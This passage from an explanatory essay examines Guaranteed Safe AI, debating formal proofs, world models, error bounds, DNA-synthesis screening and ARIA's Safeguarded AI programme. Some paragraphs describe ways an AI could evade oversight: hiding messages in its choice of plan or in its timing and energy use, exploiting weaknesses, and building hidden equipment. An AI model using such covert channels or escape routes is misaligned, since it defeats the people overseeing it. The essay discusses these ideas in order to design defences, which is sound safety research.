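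### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many world models have to include people. An accurate model of a person would be enormously complicated, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it would itself be a human-level AI system. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do, without predicting which one they will do, and requiring the verifier to check every combination.

For example, suppose a household robot must never be moving when it touches someone. It travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. If people in the house walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, a person can come 0.75 metres closer in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking by the time anyone is within 1 metre. The proof doesn't depend on where people are going or why.

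If the set also includes a child running at 6 metres per second, the distance rises to 3.25 metres, and the robot could never move in most kitchens. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but the robot less useful.

This trade-off is much worse for systems that talk to people. Someone might do almost anything after reading a sentence, so a verifier would have to reject almost every sentence. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the method a poor fit for chatbots and other problems that depend on what individuals choose to do. The method suits cases where individual choices average out, as they do in a city's demand for electricity.

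Even a system that submits only plans for approval could influence people by hiding a message in its choice of plan. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, choosing one can convey 10 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. One commenter noted that the system might still send information through its response time or energy use.

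### How much a doubtful model weakens a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for discounting a proof when the world model may be wrong. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the specification throughout with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on, so the probabilities multiply. This requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step whatever happened at the earlier ones.

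With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 99% over 10 steps, 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000. For a guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. If a system takes one step a second, even that value gives only 42% over a day. These figures are lower limits, and the real system may do much better because many errors in a model cause no harm, but a guarantee of 37% would not satisfy a regulator.

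The formula does not show how to estimate ε, but one way is to count the model's errors. If the model makes none in N independent trials, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N, so establishing a bound of 0.00001 takes about 300,000 error-free trials. At one trial a day, a river model would need about 820 years of records. A robot that takes ten steps a second would finish 300,000 steps in just over eight hours, but steps taken in one kitchen over eight hours are far from independent.

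Dalrymple and colleagues criticise testing for assuming that future conditions will resemble test conditions, and they expect powerful AI to create new ones. An estimate of ε from past errors relies on the same assumption. It may also be too low for a system that searches for the most profitable plan the verifier will accept, because the model may be wrong about some of the most profitable plans. Attackers found the rounding error in Balancer's code by this sort of search.

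The paper also suggests using several world models, each weighted by how well it fits the data. If the data leave a 5% probability that the pollutant sinks instead of mixing, the verifier can give that case a 5% weight. But this covers only the possibilities that a person or program has included.

A third approach is to compare the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and to switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. If this catches 99% of the model's errors in time, an ε of 0.001 falls to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Someone then has to establish that detection rate, which may be easier when errors show up clearly in a sensor.

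Another option is to verify only a few steps at a time. Ten steps at ε = 0.001 give 99%, but a hundred such periods in a row give 37% again, unless someone corrects the model in between. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier covers only about the next two steps and checks that the backup controller could still return the system to safety. The shield that makes a vehicle brake before it gets too close to a wall is based on similar reasoning. The backup controller needs its own proof, but it can be much simpler than the AI system.

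### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro went further in a 2023 paper, "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Both later co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which summarises their proposals.

One proposal would extend proofs down to the physical hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Simple components, such as sensors and memory, would come with proofs based on physics, and engineers would combine them into larger systems that are also proven. A component that detected tampering would erase its secret keys. The proposed hardware also includes computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. In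 important systems, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks, and AI tools would write those programs or extract them from trained networks.

Omohundro gives his argument for "the only path" in a comment on Ammann's reply to the critics. He argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in the systems around them, and that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has weaknesses. He concludes that any defence that works against powerful AI must use proofs.

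Even if both premises are true, it follows only that proofs are necessary. A proof rules out only the attacks that its model describes. Omohundro acknowledges that ruling out physical attacks requires a model of the device and a defined class of attackers. An attacker outside that class, such as one who bribes a technician, could still succeed. The claim that proofs would be enough to control such systems therefore depends on the models, which the critics focused on.

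### Proofs about models and the world itself

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, started from the premise that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, much as Smith and Fetzer had argued. Engineers verified the onboard software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but Dickson pointed out that they did not prove that the lander would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

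Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, an over-approximation might allow any temperature below 50 degrees. It is correct if the temperature stays below 50, even though it does not predict the exact temperature.

Commenting on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and non-vacuous, meaning true of the real system and still useful. It is certainly true that a river carries at least zero litres, but a verifier using only that bound would reject every release. A bound of at least 400 million litres is useful, but a drought could make it false. Engineers have found limits that are both reliable and useful for aircraft over a few seconds. Nobody has done so for a national economy, so his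 doubt seems justified for the most ambitious applications but not for all.

Dickson's next premise is that a proof about the world needs detailed data about its starting state. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that predict one exact future. The verifier can approve a release of 80 kg given only that the flow is at least 400 million litres. Her argument is stronger, except in chaotic systems, where a small difference at the start can lead to very different outcomes. Ammann herself excludes problems in which chaos dominates.

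Dickson also argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. Omohundro replied, in the discussion of Dickson's article, that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have built reliable models on them. Another participant objected that nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from those laws alone. Engineers in each field use their own approximations and fit them to measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

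They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weak because such a system could choose a plan whose effects are easy to predict, while a gatekeeper needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. People might also be unable to read the AI system's own model.

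Dickson also doubted that advocates could deliver failure rates of 0%. Ammann's reply on this point is convincing. A proof that the probability of failure is at most 1% is still a proof, and the definition of guaranteed safe AI explicitly allows it.

### What the method leaves unsolved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large neural network, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for systems as large as current language models. Their gatekeeper checks only what the AI system proposes, so this objection does not affect their design.

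Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that a world model just moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage if someone then checks them. The assumption behind the Airbus braking logic at Warsaw was easy to state, and engineers could calculate when it would fail. But writing an assumption about how a society would respond to a new technology as a formula doesn't make it any easier to check.

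A participant in the discussion of Dickson's article distinguished two kinds of security proof. The first shows that attackers can't make a program misbehave, which may be difficult to prove but concerns only that program. The second shows that the program will never harm anything else, such as an old database server on the internet with an unknown bug. An innocent-looking series of requests might trigger the bug, and nobody can include every other system's code in the proof.

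Omohundro's approach suggests a partial answer, which is to verify the infrastructure that AI might attack. One would then prove that the server has no such bug, instead of proving that every program on the internet avoids it. But another participant pointed out that an AI system could also build its own equipment somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge".

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that society can avoid the risk by building only tools, meaning AI systems that solve problems but take no actions. A short loop of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing each answer to a robot. He also expects machine learning to outperform ordinary software at the tasks machine learning does best. Omohundro replies that this is why the infrastructure needs gatekeepers. A gatekeeper works whether the request comes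 from a tool or an agent, but only if every route to the equipment passes through it.

His broadest complaint is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann suggests uses such as electrical grids, supply chains and the security of critical software. She argues that these would make society much harder to attack, and that many narrow applications could add up to wide protection. That answers part of the complaint, but it leaves out the open-ended work that makes general AI systems valuable. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. This matters because developers may not accept a gatekeeper that blocks most of what their systems can do.

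Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until AI was already too dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models for people to check. The proofs for 123 software libraries bear out their shared expectation that AI would help with proofs. Language models have also become fairly good at specifying small programming tasks, which gives Ammann some support, though neither result involves modelling physical systems such as a river or a human body.

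Finally, Dickson asked how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann still lists this as a problem that needs further work.

### Two claims about DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines build DNA from a sequence of letters that a user enters. Both sides used these machines as an example because a dangerous order could help someone make a pathogen. However, they were often discussing different properties.

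The narrower property is "the machine never makes a sequence on this list". A program can check it by comparing each order with the list, and the proof requires no biology. Dalrymple and colleagues include a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. The proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

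Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The machine would refuse all others. This rule is also easy to state in terms of the machine's inputs, and it covers unknown dangers if the board makes no mistakes. But researchers would need approval for every new sequence, and almost all of the about 1.6 × 10^60 possible 100-letter sequences would be off the list.

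The broader property is "the machine never makes anything harmful". Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for this, and said it would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had meant only the list. However, the paper he co-wrote with Dalrymple also describes an AI system that decides, for any sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The system's world model would have to cover "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The critics therefore had good reason to object to the broader proposal, although they were wrong about the narrower one.

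Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann suggests checking an intermediate property instead, whether the virus can enter a cell, since it can't infect a person otherwise. One could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She acknowledges that this rule would also reject some useful gene therapies.

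This is a sufficient rule, like minimum separation between aircraft, but it has much weaker support because the proof would need reliable limits on how thousands of proteins interact. It would also cover only infection of human cells, and a toxin or a virus that destroys crops could do great harm without infecting human cells. Ammann considers the full scheme too hard for current technology.

### ARIA's change of course

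ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the main attempt to build such a system. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and then to use these demonstrations to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

ARIA later cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications were due to close. The phase would have funded a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple, who was then the programme's director, explained the decision in an interview ARIA published that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He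 had already concluded that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants.

The programme shifted its focus to the tools themselves and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner than he once thought, so the programme needed results sooner, and information technology projects give faster feedback.

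Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to the tools. Ammann also gives a political reason not mentioned in the interview, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and an earlier American military programme showed that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand expert attackers on real systems such as a helicopter. Work on energy, transport and medical devices is to follow as the tools improve. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025) announced a similar turn towards security by the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI.

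None of this shows that the original design fails. ARIA gave up the machine-learning phase because it expected others to develop the same abilities, and gatekeepers could work technically even if governments never agreed to require them. But the change postpones the evidence that would settle the dispute. Hatfield-Dodds had called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test it. The first tests will now be in cybersecurity, where the critics already expected formal methods to work.

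A verified firewall could guarantee that only authorised commands reach a power station, but not that those commands keep the grid stable. Stability depends on demand, the weather and the other power stations, so a proof would need a world model that includes them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists how quickly it can move beyond cybersecurity as one of its open questions.
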